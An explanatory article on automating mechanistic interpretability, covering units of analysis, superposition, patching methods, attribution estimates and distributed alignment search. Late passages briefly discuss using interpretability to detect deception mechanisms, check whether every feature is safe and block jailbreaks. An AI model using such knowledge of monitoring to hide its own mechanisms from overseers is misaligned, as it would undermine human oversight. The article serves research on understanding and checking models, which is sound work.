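# Automating mechanistic interpretability: how the choice of unit of analysis decides what can be automated

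## Networks, their parts and the steps of interpretation

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network's internal parts compute its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose numerical settings are learned from data rather than individually chosen by a programmer, so no design document explains why it gave a certain answer. Researchers have to work backwards from the finished network, and for a long time they did this by hand, one part at a time. Current models are too large for that. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a shift "from manual to assisted analysis", in which software picks out candidate parts and language models describe them.

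Anyone using such software must first tell it what counts as a part of a network. There are several options, and the easiest way to understand them is to follow a piece of text through a network.

### From text to activations

Most of this research concerns the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a vector, or list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as a communication channel. The stream has one vector for each token position, and every layer takes its input from that vector and adds its output back to it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

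Each layer has two halves, an attention part and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron). If h is the stream on entering a layer, and one ignores a rescaling step, then

h′ = h + Attention(h), and after that h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Because each step is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers before it. This helps interpretation, since one can ask what a single component contributed to the sum. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.

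The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel and move information between positions. Each head gives a weight to every token it can draw on, mixes information from those tokens' streams according to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. With the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a head might carry information about the landmark to the last position, where the model has to produce "Rome".

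The MLP block treats each position separately. In its standard form it computes

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂.

The matrix W₁ maps the stream to a longer vector, typically about four times as long. The function σ then acts on each entry of that vector separately (a common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero), and W₂ maps the result back to the stream's length. The entries of the long middle vector are the neurons, so a model whose stream has 1,000 entries would have roughly 4,000 neurons in every layer.

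The numbers inside W₁, W₂ and the matrices of the attention heads are weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every input text. Activations are the numbers that the network computes on a particular text, such as the value of one neuron at one token. Researchers can divide either weights or activations into units, and so far most have chosen activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) counts this as a weakness of the field, because the weights and the nonlinear functions together carry out the computation.

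### Neurons, directions and superposition

The activations of a layer with n neurons form a point in an n-dimensional space, with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons. The direction's strength on a given input is the sum of the neurons' activations, each multiplied by its weight. A single neuron is a direction with one weight of 1 and the rest 0.

The neuron axes inside an MLP block are arguably special, because σ acts on each of them separately. The residual stream has no special axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, and rotate every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. A single entry of the stream is therefore a more arbitrary unit than a neuron.

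Even so, neurons are not easy to understand. The standard example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images they generated to excite it showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and they found no subtle property common to all of them, though researchers reopened the question in 2026. Language models have such neurons too. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

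A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which changing the neuron's value must also alter the model's behaviour with respect to each of those things. On either definition, polysemantic neurons make the weights between them hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections, which nobody can consider individually.

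Whether things count as "unrelated" depends on someone's decision about which things belong together. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) illustrates this with two tiny networks that sort points of a plane into its four quadrants. If the points are described using the usual horizontal and vertical axes, one network has neurons with single meanings and the other has polysemantic ones. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, these classifications swap, although neither network has changed. An automated count of polysemantic neurons therefore depends on which concepts someone has chosen to treat as elementary.

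The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. Olah and colleagues arrived at the idea from a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects cars quite cleanly, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car signal is spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. So long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture, later layers can still recover the dog signal with little confusion. The residual stream of a language model looks even more crowded. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the stream's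 dimensions by about 100 to 1.

Superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes polysemanticity, which is observed, from superposition, which is one explanation of it. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two concepts, the first along the direction (1, 1) and the second along (1, −1). The directions are at right angles and there are no more concepts than neurons, so nothing is in superposition. Yet each neuron's value changes with both concepts, so both neurons are polysemantic.

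In another example, from Bricken and colleagues, a model has a single neuron, which is either on or off, and must predict the next token. The input has one of four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict the token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has three equally likely options, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always has two equally likely options, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The second arrangement has the lower loss, so training favours a polysemantic neuron even where superposition is impossible.

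The remedy depends on the explanation. For the two diagonal concepts, researchers need only rotate the axes and study two directions instead of two neurons. Under superposition there are more directions than neurons, so researchers need a tool such as a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns a large dictionary of directions. Neither remedy would work in the one-neuron model, because A and B produce the same activation and no recombination of activations can separate them.

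### Intervening on a part

The simplest way to study a chosen unit is to collect the inputs on which it is most active and look for what they have in common. This takes little effort but can be badly misleading. Sharkey and colleagues note that the method often yields a plausible explanation even for an arbitrarily chosen direction. They also cite work on BERT, an early language model, in which human annotators found dramatically different meanings in the same directions depending on which dataset the examples came from. Probes, which are small classifiers that predict a concept from a network's activations, can also mislead because they can succeed on activations that have no influence on the output. Both methods provide only correlational evidence. To learn whether the network uses a part, researchers have to change that part and observe the effect on the output.

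Ablation is the less precise of the two common ways to do this. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher sets the output of one MLP block to zero, or to its average over many texts, and checks whether the model still answers "Rome". If it doesn't, the block mattered, but it is hard to tell what it contributed. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the activations also carry the information that the text is in English and that the sentence states a location, and losing either could spoil the answer.

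Activation patching is more precise. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the block's output, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing the block's output with the saved one. The prompts differ only in the landmark, so if the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the block carried information about the landmark.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the size of the effect as a fraction. They run a clean prompt, then a corrupted prompt with a different answer, then the corrupted prompt again with one activation restored from the clean run. In each run they take the gap between the logits of the two answers, and compute

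effect = (patched gap − corrupted gap) / (clean gap − corrupted gap).

A value of 0 means the restored activation made no difference, and 1 means it fully recovered the original behaviour. If the gap is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75.

Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether a part is sufficient for the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary mechanism that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize": an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the completion, so both are necessary. Restoring the neuron alone brings the completion back. Restoring the head alone does not, because the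 word "Peace" is still missing, so a program that only tested for sufficiency would miss the head.

Interventions can also mislead. Some networks contain backup heads, which take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so an important head looked less than a third as important as it was. The choice of corrupted prompt also matters. When Zhang and Nanda looked for the MLP layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, adding random noise to the subject's name gave a peak two to five times as high as swapping in another name. They suspect that the noise puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Causal evidence is still the better kind, but a pipeline that collects it automatically has these choices built in, and its users may never examine them.

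### Three steps, and who does them

Sharkey and colleagues divide this sort of reverse engineering into three steps. In decomposition, the researcher breaks the network into parts. In description, they propose what activates each part, what effects it has, or preferably both. In validation, they test whether the description predicts the network's behaviour. If it doesn't, they revise either the description or the decomposition.

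In the early work, decomposition took almost no effort, because researchers used the neurons, attention heads and whole layers that the architecture supplied. The effort went into the other two steps. Distill, the online journal that published the InceptionV1 research, estimated that the network had around 10,000 neurons and judged that a group willing to go through them one by one could cover them all. Olah and colleagues describe thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons. They gave seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves. Their methods included generating images to excite the neurons, drawing artificial curves at many angles, reading the detection procedure off the weights, and setting the weights of a replacement by hand to see whether it behaved like the original.

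Software now does part of each step. Sparse autoencoders extract millions of directions without anyone labelling examples. Language models describe a unit from the text excerpts on which it is most active. A language model can then test the description by using it to predict where the unit will be active in other text. Other programs run patching experiments, or fast approximations to them, over a whole network to find its circuit for a task, the subset of parts and connections that performs the task.

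People still choose the kind of unit and the task, and they have also done much of the work of turning a list of relevant parts into an explanation. A simple sweep can miss some of those parts. Zhang and Nanda patched every attention head in GPT-2 small, one at a time, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier researchers had mapped the heads involved, including three that copy the correct name into the answer. Using the logit gap as its measure, the sweep found only one of those three, and Zhang and Nanda concluded that a full map needed extensive manual inspection as well as a finer form of patching. Early in 2025 Sharkey and colleagues judged that even fully automating the pipelines of the time would not give satisfactory explanations, partly because the available decompositions were flawed. Language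 models have improved a great deal since then, which helps with writing descriptions and designing tests but helps less with a poor choice of parts.

A poor choice of unit tends to create extra work in a later step. Most automated methods give each neuron a single fixed description, which will be either vague or incomplete if the neuron is polysemantic. *NeuronScope* (2026) addresses this with several language-model agents that sort the inputs that excite a neuron into groups, describe the groups, and revise the descriptions against the neuron's measured activity. For one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, the groups were well separated. This approach seems sensible, but it adds work to the description step to fix a problem caused by choosing neurons as the unit. A learned dictionary of directions may be easier to describe, but it requires training a second network, which may itself misrepresent the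 first. A low validation score also doesn't show whether the unit or its description is at fault, because either can cause it. Decomposition therefore comes first, and the question is how the choice of unit affects the automation of description and validation.

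## What an automated pipeline needs from its unit of analysis

An automated pipeline runs decomposition, description and validation in a loop. Each of its six steps requires the unit of analysis to have a particular property.

1. List the units. There has to be a finite list that software can produce.
2. Measure each unit on many inputs. The unit needs a definite value on any input.
3. Describe it. A language model, the explainer, writes the description, and a short one has to be enough.
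4. Score the description. Another model, the scorer, tests it on new inputs. The score is of lasting use only if the unit is stable, meaning that a rerun of the method finds the same unit again.
5. Intervene on the unit. Software has to be able to change the unit and observe the effect on the output.
6. Combine the results. Together, the units have to account for the whole computation.

A poor result sends the pipeline back to step 1 or step 3.

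### Why each step imposes its requirement

Neurons and attention heads are easy to list because the architecture defines them, but directions are harder because a layer has infinitely many. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) note in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that finding the useful directions requires something from outside the network, such as a classifier or an autoencoder. Some pipelines are given a list of units at the start. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent that forms its own hypotheses and designs its own experiments, but it is given a list of the components that take part in the task, and its findings are limited to those components.

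Researchers can read a neuron's activation directly for any text. Weights are the same for every input, so a method that uses pieces of the weights as units must define how much the network relies on each piece for a given text. Sharkey and colleagues raise this problem for anomaly detection, where software flags a model that acts for abnormal reasons. Such software could work without descriptions of the mechanisms, but it would have to detect which ones were active. Sparse autoencoders show which directions are active, but this is not the same as showing which mechanisms are active.

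A unit can be easy to measure but hard to describe. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of the word "Socrates" in the syllogism that concludes he is mortal. Software may correctly find that a model's answer depends on this word, but that doesn't show whether the word mattered as a particular name, as the subject of a premise, or as a term in a logical argument. Zhang and Wang also want few units to be active on any one input, because nobody can use an explanation with a thousand units, however clear each one is.

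Their other criteria come from an ideal in which units and concepts match one to one. Suppose a layer uses 1,000 concepts. With 800 units, some concepts have no unit or some units cover several concepts, while with 1,200, some units are idle or several share a concept. The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that someone has fixed the set of concepts and the level of detail, and Zhang and Wang acknowledge that nobody has a full list of concepts for language models.

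Stability is a problem because equally good solutions can contain different units. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causality in interpretability, gives the example of an autoencoder trained only to reproduce its input. If its internal coordinates are rotated or otherwise remixed and the decoder undoes the remix, the output is exactly the same. A unit that stands for speech in one solution may therefore blend speech and music in another that is just as good. Extra constraints such as sparsity rule out many solutions but need not leave only one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that separately trained sparse autoencoders can differ in their individual features while reproducing the same subspaces (the planes, or higher-dimensional equivalents, that several directions span).

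For the intervention step, Mueller and colleagues treat a unit as a mediator, an intermediate cause between input and output, and measure its indirect effect:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)).

Here m is a measure of the output, x is the input, z₁ is the unit's natural value on that input, and z₂ is the value the researcher replaces it with. If the gap between two logits is 4 in a normal run and 1 after the researcher sets the unit to zero, the indirect effect is 3. A good description score can't replace this measurement because, as Joshi and colleagues point out, it shows only that the description separates inputs that activate the unit from inputs that don't.

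A large indirect effect also doesn't show what the unit does. Hu and colleagues compare ablation to experiments on zebra finches, where suddenly silencing one song region of the brain disrupts singing at once, but birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate effect comes partly from disruption elsewhere in the brain, and the effect of ablating a unit may also come partly from disruption elsewhere in the network.

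The final step, combining results, usually assumes that the units' contributions can be added together. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports that in many cases some of the units that influence behaviour are products of two vectors, one for a role (say, the subject of a sentence) and one for what fills it. A list of single directions might contain both vectors but omit how the network combines them. According to *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), another obstacle is that circuit diagrams and feature lists tend to stay in the notebooks and scripts of the studies that produced them, in forms that are hard to search or combine.

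### An example with two coordinates

The layer from the discussion of superposition, with two neurons and two diagonal concepts, also shows how a bad unit affects the later steps. Take the neurons' values as coordinates 1 and 2, call the concepts A and B, and scale their directions to length 1, so that A lies along (0.71, 0.71) and B along (0.71, −0.71). If the strengths of the concepts on some input are a and b, then

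coordinate 1 = 0.71(a + b), and coordinate 2 = 0.71(a − b).

A pipeline that uses the coordinates as its units will find coordinate 1 active whenever either concept is present, and the explainer will label it "A or B". The label is accurate and should score well.

Now suppose the input contains only A, at strength 1. The activation is (0.71, 0.71), and setting coordinate 1 to zero changes it to (0, 0.71). The strength of A is now 0 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5. The strength of B is 0 × 0.71 − 0.71 × 0.71, or about −0.5. The ablation has removed half of A and created a negative amount of B, which was not in the input. Later layers may never have received a negative value of B in training.

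If the pipeline instead rotates the axes by 45 degrees and uses the directions of A and B as its units, each unit has one meaning and one effect:

| Experiment | Unit is coordinate 1 | Unit is the direction of A |
|---|---|---|
| Short label | "A or B" | "A" |
| Set the unit to zero when only A is present | A = 0.5, B = −0.5 | A = 0, B = 0 |
| Set the unit to zero when both are present | A = 0, B = 0 | A = 0, B = 1 |
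| Copy the unit's value from a B-only input into an A-only input | No change | A = 0, B = 0 |

Ablating coordinate 1 damages A, but patching it between an A input and a B input has no effect because its value is 0.71 in both.

A better explainer would not fix this. It could replace "A or B" with "0.71 times the sum of the strengths of A and B", which predicts the coordinate perfectly, but the experimental results would be the same. A reader with such formulas for both coordinates could work out what each ablation would do, but only by solving for the strengths of A and B, which amounts to changing the unit of analysis.

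Finding the right rotation automatically is a separate problem. Both pairs of axes reproduce the activations perfectly, so reconstruction error can't be used to choose between them. Sparsity favors the rotated axes if A and B rarely occur together, because most inputs then need one active unit instead of two. But if A and B nearly always occur together at equal strength, the activation is usually about (1.4, 0), so the original axes are sparser. A method that rewards sparsity would then keep "A and B" as a single unit. That would be a mistake if the network ever treats A and B differently.

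Some evidence suggests that bad units limit pipelines in practice more than bad explainers do. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three interpretability researchers sort the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder trained on Gemma-2-9b, an open-weight language model. Each feature came with descriptions by three language models. By the researchers' labels, about half of the features were well described. Depending on the researcher, 84% to 89% of the failures seemed to have no coherent pattern to describe, and the explainers had missed a pattern in only 10% to 16%. Kim and colleagues conclude that retraining the autoencoder would address most of the failures and that refining the explainers' prompts would not help with those.

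The percentages are unreliable because each researcher gave a final label to only about a hundred features by hand, and a classifier extended these labels to the rest with poor accuracy. In the hand-labelled sample, incoherent features still outnumbered missed patterns by at least two to one, though the software had chosen many of the features in this sample because they were ambiguous. A person can also fail to see a pattern that exists. One researcher rejected the label "missing" for a feature, then looked again and recognised the pattern in phrases such as "citation omitted".

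In one case from the same study, the units were flawed even though their descriptions were fine. One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not to "state", which had its own feature. The researcher noticed this arbitrary boundary only by reading the two features' examples side by side, so a pipeline that checks one unit at a time would have passed both.

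### Whether there has to be one right unit

This supports Sharkey and colleagues' doubt that fully automating the early-2025 pipelines would have explained models satisfactorily. Even the scoring step may not expose a bad unit, since Joshi and colleagues cite work in which descriptions scored well on random structure. A pipeline can therefore complete every step on the wrong units without any sign of trouble, and speeding it up only produces more descriptions of those units.

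But it isn't obvious what the right units would be, and researchers don't agree on what "feature", their usual word for them, means. Joshi and colleagues find that interpretability papers use it for a neuron, a direction, an element of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary (now the dominant usage) or a node in a circuit. Their own definition covers any subspace, whether or not it means anything to a person. In the neighbouring field of causal representation learning, researchers mean the true factors that generated the data. In the two-coordinate example, coordinate 1, the direction of A and the entire plane are each a feature under at least one of these definitions, so a claim to have described every feature of a layer means little without a stated definition.

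The most ambitious hope is that networks have canonical units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) defines these as a unique set of units that is complete, meaning it leaves nothing out, and atomic, meaning none of its units divides into smaller ones. If software could find such a set, one good run per network would be enough, and different researchers' results would be compatible. Leask and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders do not supply one, and they are unsure whether one exists. They recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

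Many researchers would say that this is enough. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems where it can measure progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for the real goal. By that standard, a unit has to be fit for a purpose, and it hardly matters whether it is the one true unit. For example, in the two-coordinate layer, a monitor that only has to tell A from B needs no rotation or canonical unit, because it can read the sign of coordinate 2, which is positive for A and negative for B.

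Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy is informative only if the unit captures something that matters beyond the proxy's own data, and they cite classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features that failed when the inputs changed. The objection is fair, but it doesn't make a canonical unit necessary. They themselves propose that different tasks need units specified to different degrees. Under their proposal, a yes-or-no classifier can use any linear recombination of the right coordinates. Steering a model towards a concept requires the right subspace, though not the right axes within it, and editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual units. They leave the minimum requirement for each task to be determined by experiments.

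Completeness matters most when the aim is to show that something is absent. Lewis Smith's essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* discusses other researchers' plan to check whether every feature in a network is safe. Smith argues that the plan implies a strong version of the feature hypothesis, and that this version is probably untrue. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has expressed a similar hope that looking inside models might make it possible to block all jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Blocking all of them is a very demanding goal, because nobody checks a mechanism that is missing from the list of units.

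Other aims leave much more room for error. Introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, Robert Wiblin wrote that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should still help, provided that other techniques fill the gaps. Suppose a pipeline has a 90% chance of finding each mechanism, independently of the others. If any one of three mechanisms could be used to change a behaviour, the chance of finding at least one is 99.9%. If the network contains twenty harmful mechanisms, the chance of finding them all is about 12%. Even at 99% per mechanism it is only 82%, and without a complete list nobody would know how many there were to find.

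Sharkey and colleagues are pessimistic mainly about automating full explanations and claims that something is absent from a model. They are more hopeful about evaluations that look for signs of deception. A crude method might not distinguish features that recognise deception from the dangerous mechanisms that cause it, but if it flags both, it still catches those mechanisms.

For full explanations, Hu and colleagues suggest treating the unit as a hypothesis. A researcher who finds a neuron that seems to carry out a computation should check whether the rest of the layer can do it without that neuron, and one who finds a pattern across many neurons should check whether a few would be enough. Whatever stays the same across training runs and models is the better candidate for a unit, even if it is more abstract than the one the researcher started with. This seems like good advice for automated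 pipelines too, although Hu and colleagues offer it as a principle and do not test it. A pipeline that followed it would have to search over several kinds of unit, some of which take far more compute to search than others.

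## How hard it is to search over each kind of unit

How hard a search is depends mainly on how many candidates there are. Layers, attention heads and neurons form finite lists, so software can test every one. Directions form a continuous space, so they can't all be listed. The list of possible sets of neurons is finite but far too long to test in full. The survey by Mueller and colleagues organises search methods around these differences. GPT-2 small, one of the most studied language models in interpretability research, is a convenient size for illustrating these differences with numbers.

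GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and 3,072 MLP neurons, for a total of 144 heads and 36,864 neurons. The neurons form about 6.8 × 10^8 pairs. A set of any size can include or omit each neuron, so there are 2^36,864 possible sets, a number with more than 11,000 digits. Even the 144 heads form about 2 × 10^43 sets. A direction in the residual stream has 768 coefficients. Trying only ten values for each would give 10^768 candidates, and the direction that matters would probably lie between them.

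The kinds of unit with the fewest candidates to search are the least informative. A whole layer encodes many features and plays many causal roles, so learning that layer 7 matters explains little, though it tells a researcher where to look more closely. Attention heads are more specific, but each one outputs a vector and usually has several functions.

### Testing units one at a time

Exhaustive search scores every unit and keeps the units with the highest scores. To score a unit, researchers change its value, typically to the value it takes on a counterfactual prompt (one that calls for a different answer). The score is usually the indirect effect, which is the output measure before the change minus the measure after it.

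A single normal run on a prompt can serve as the baseline for every unit, but each unit needs its own patched forward pass (a run of the model from input to output with that unit changed). Changing a unit alters the input to every later layer, so the model has to recompute those layers for each unit. With N units and P prompts, the search takes about N × P patched passes.

Suppose a computer runs 1,000 forward passes a second and each test uses 100 prompts. Testing all the heads in GPT-2 small one at a time takes 14 seconds, and testing all the neurons takes about an hour. Testing all pairs of neurons takes more than two years.

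Larger models have more units, and each pass takes more compute. Researchers also often count the same neuron at different token positions as different units. By this count, Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neurons for a prompt of 1,024 tokens (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*).

An advantage of exhaustive search is that it requires no theory of how the model does the task. But it takes a lot of compute, and it tests units separately, so two neurons that can compensate for each other, as backup heads do, can both score zero. Testing the two together would reveal them, but an exhaustive search over pairs would take two years.

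Researchers therefore look for good sets without trying them all. A greedy search adds or removes one unit at a time. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, describes another option, which is to learn a mask. The mask gives each unit or connection a number between 0 (fully ablated) and 1 (fully kept). Training adjusts all the numbers together to keep as few parts as possible while changing the model's behaviour little. Rounding each number to 0 or 1 then gives a set. One training run replaces the search over 2^N sets, but it doesn't guarantee the best one. The mask method in the benchmark also needed too much memory for the larger models.

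### Estimating every effect at once

Attribution patching is a much cheaper way to score single units. Let M(a) be the output measure as a function of one unit's activation a, with the rest of the input fixed, and let a′ be the unit's activation on the counterfactual prompt. A Taylor expansion gives

M(a′) = M(a) + (a′ − a)M′(a) + ½(a′ − a)²M″(a) + …

Dropping the squared term and everything after it leaves

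M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) × M′(a).

The estimated change is the counterfactual activation minus the actual one, multiplied by the gradient of the output measure. If a neuron's activation is 2 on the actual prompt and 0.5 on the counterfactual, and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated change is (0.5 − 2) × 0.4 = −0.6. The indirect effect subtracts in the opposite order, so its sign is reversed. For a head, whose output is a vector, the estimated change is the sum of the products for each entry.

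A forward pass on the actual prompt gives a for every unit, and a forward pass on the counterfactual gives every a′. One backward pass gives all the gradients, because it starts at the output and computes each layer's gradients from those of the layer after it, as in training. For 100 pairs of prompts, the method needs 200 forward and 100 backward passes, whether the units are 144 heads or 36,864 neurons. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applies the same formula to the connections between units, with the same number of passes.

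The estimate can be wrong because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in the activation, while patching makes a large one. Kramár and colleagues identify two common ways an important unit can get a score near zero.

One source of error in the linear estimate is saturation in the attention heads. If only one token's score varies, the attention it receives follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at both ends. At a score of 6, the token gets 99.8% of the attention and the slope is about 0.0025. If the counterfactual score is −2, the attention falls to 12%, a drop of 88 percentage points, but the linear estimate is a drop of only 2 points (8 × 0.0025). Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the later steps, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

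Gradient-based estimates can also be wrong when a neuron's effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the output measure by 5 directly but lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, for a true total of 0.5. If the estimate of the second effect is 10% too large, the estimated total is 0.05. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates, which requires one more backward pass per layer.

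These errors are often too large to ignore. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared attribution patching's estimates with exact patching for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most influential units, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the full range of true effects. A GPT-2 head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the estimate. Most of the error came from how later parts of the network responded to the change, rather than from the curvature of the patched unit itself. Correcting for the unit's own curvature made the estimates worse, with errors above 750%.

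Zhang and Wang instead compute the squared term of the expansion for the whole downstream network, which takes one more backward pass per unit. With the change split into five smaller steps, this method cut the error for Llama-3.1-8B from 20% to under 4% on a task of choosing the right name, but only from 53% to 49% on recalling facts. For one small model, the single-step version more than doubled the error.

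Another way to correct the estimates is to measure some effects exactly. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a given prompt many units' errors have the same sign. They patched a small sample of units, took the median error and shifted the estimates for all the other units by it. With 256 exact measurements per layer, the error in Gemma-2-9B fell by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same computing time on patching the units with the largest estimates. When they learned each unit's typical error from earlier prompts, the error in estimates of its average effect on factual completion fell by 75% to 79%, though by their projections this saves computing time overall only when used over a few thousand prompts.

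A sensible pipeline would rank the units with attribution patching, then check the top of the list with exact patching. This check removes false positives, but it doesn't recover important units that attribution patching ranked too low. Kramár and colleagues therefore also patch random groups of the remaining units to put a statistical limit on what the ranking may have missed.

Exact patching doesn't always work better than attribution patching when the goal is to find a set of connections that work together. In the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues measured how far the behaviour of the selected parts departed from the full model's, with 0 as the best score. Exact patching scored 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.49 on a small Qwen model, where a refined version of attribution patching scored 0.02. They used fewer examples for exact patching because it was slow, which may explain the difference. Exact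 patching also measures each connection separately, so it can mispredict what happens when many change together.

### Searching a continuous space

Gradients can guide a search through directions, but the researcher has to decide what counts as a good direction. In supervised methods, that criterion comes from labels or from a hypothesis about the network.

Researchers need labeled examples to find a direction with a probe. For instance, they might collect sentences marked as past or present tense, record the activations at one layer, and train a linear classifier to predict the tense. The classifier's coefficients define the direction. This is quick, but the network may not use that direction, so researchers can remove it from the activations and see whether the output changes. The network may still hold the same information along other directions, so some methods repeat the training and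 removal until a linear classifier can no longer recover the label.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, builds the causal test into the search. It comes from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The researcher proposes an algorithm that the network might implement, picks a variable in it, and looks for the subspace that plays the role of that variable. They illustrate this with a small network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and has to answer "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden units are the inputs turned by 20 degrees:

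h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. The proposed algorithm simply stores the two inputs and combines them with AND.

Suppose we run the network on (0, 1) but replace h₁ with its value on (1, 1). If h₁ stored the first input, the network would behave as if both inputs were 1 and answer "true". But h₁ is 0.60 on (1, 1) and h₂ is still 0.94, so the sum is only 1.54, the network answers "false", and the hypothesis appears to fail. If we rotate the axes back by 20 degrees before the swap, the first coordinate is exactly x₁, the sum becomes 1.88, and the network answers "true". The network does store the first input, but along a direction that combines h₁ and h₂.

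DAS finds the rotation by gradient descent. It starts with an arbitrary rotation, makes many such swaps, compares the network's outputs with the algorithm's, and adjusts the rotation to reduce the disagreement. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps on which the two outputs agree. Geiger and colleagues reached 100% on a network that classifies whether two pairs of objects are both matching or both mismatched.

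The continuous search still requires a discrete search over layers, token positions and numbers of dimensions. Someone has to make these choices, and each new one requires another training run. A full rotation of GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 × 768 entries, about 590,000. *RAVEL* (2024), another benchmark, reduces this number by learning only the few directions that make up the subspace. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns the number of dimensions during training, so nobody has to try several.

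Supervision seems to help. One task in the MIB benchmark was to find where Gemma-2 stores the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. Averaged over layers, DAS reached 76% accuracy, compared with 63% for a learned selection of ordinary coordinates and 54% for a selection of sparse autoencoder features. But for the "carry the one" step in addition, all three methods scored between 31% and 33%. These low scores could mean either that the model adds numbers in some other way or that it does carry the one and the methods failed to find it.

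The need for a hypothesis is a limitation because people guess wrong. Researchers studying a network trained on the board game Othello first assumed that it tracked black and white pieces. Later work found that it tracked "my pieces" and "the opponent's pieces", labels that swap at every turn. Mueller and colleagues suggest in their survey that language models could propose hypotheses for DAS to test, which would remove much of the human work.

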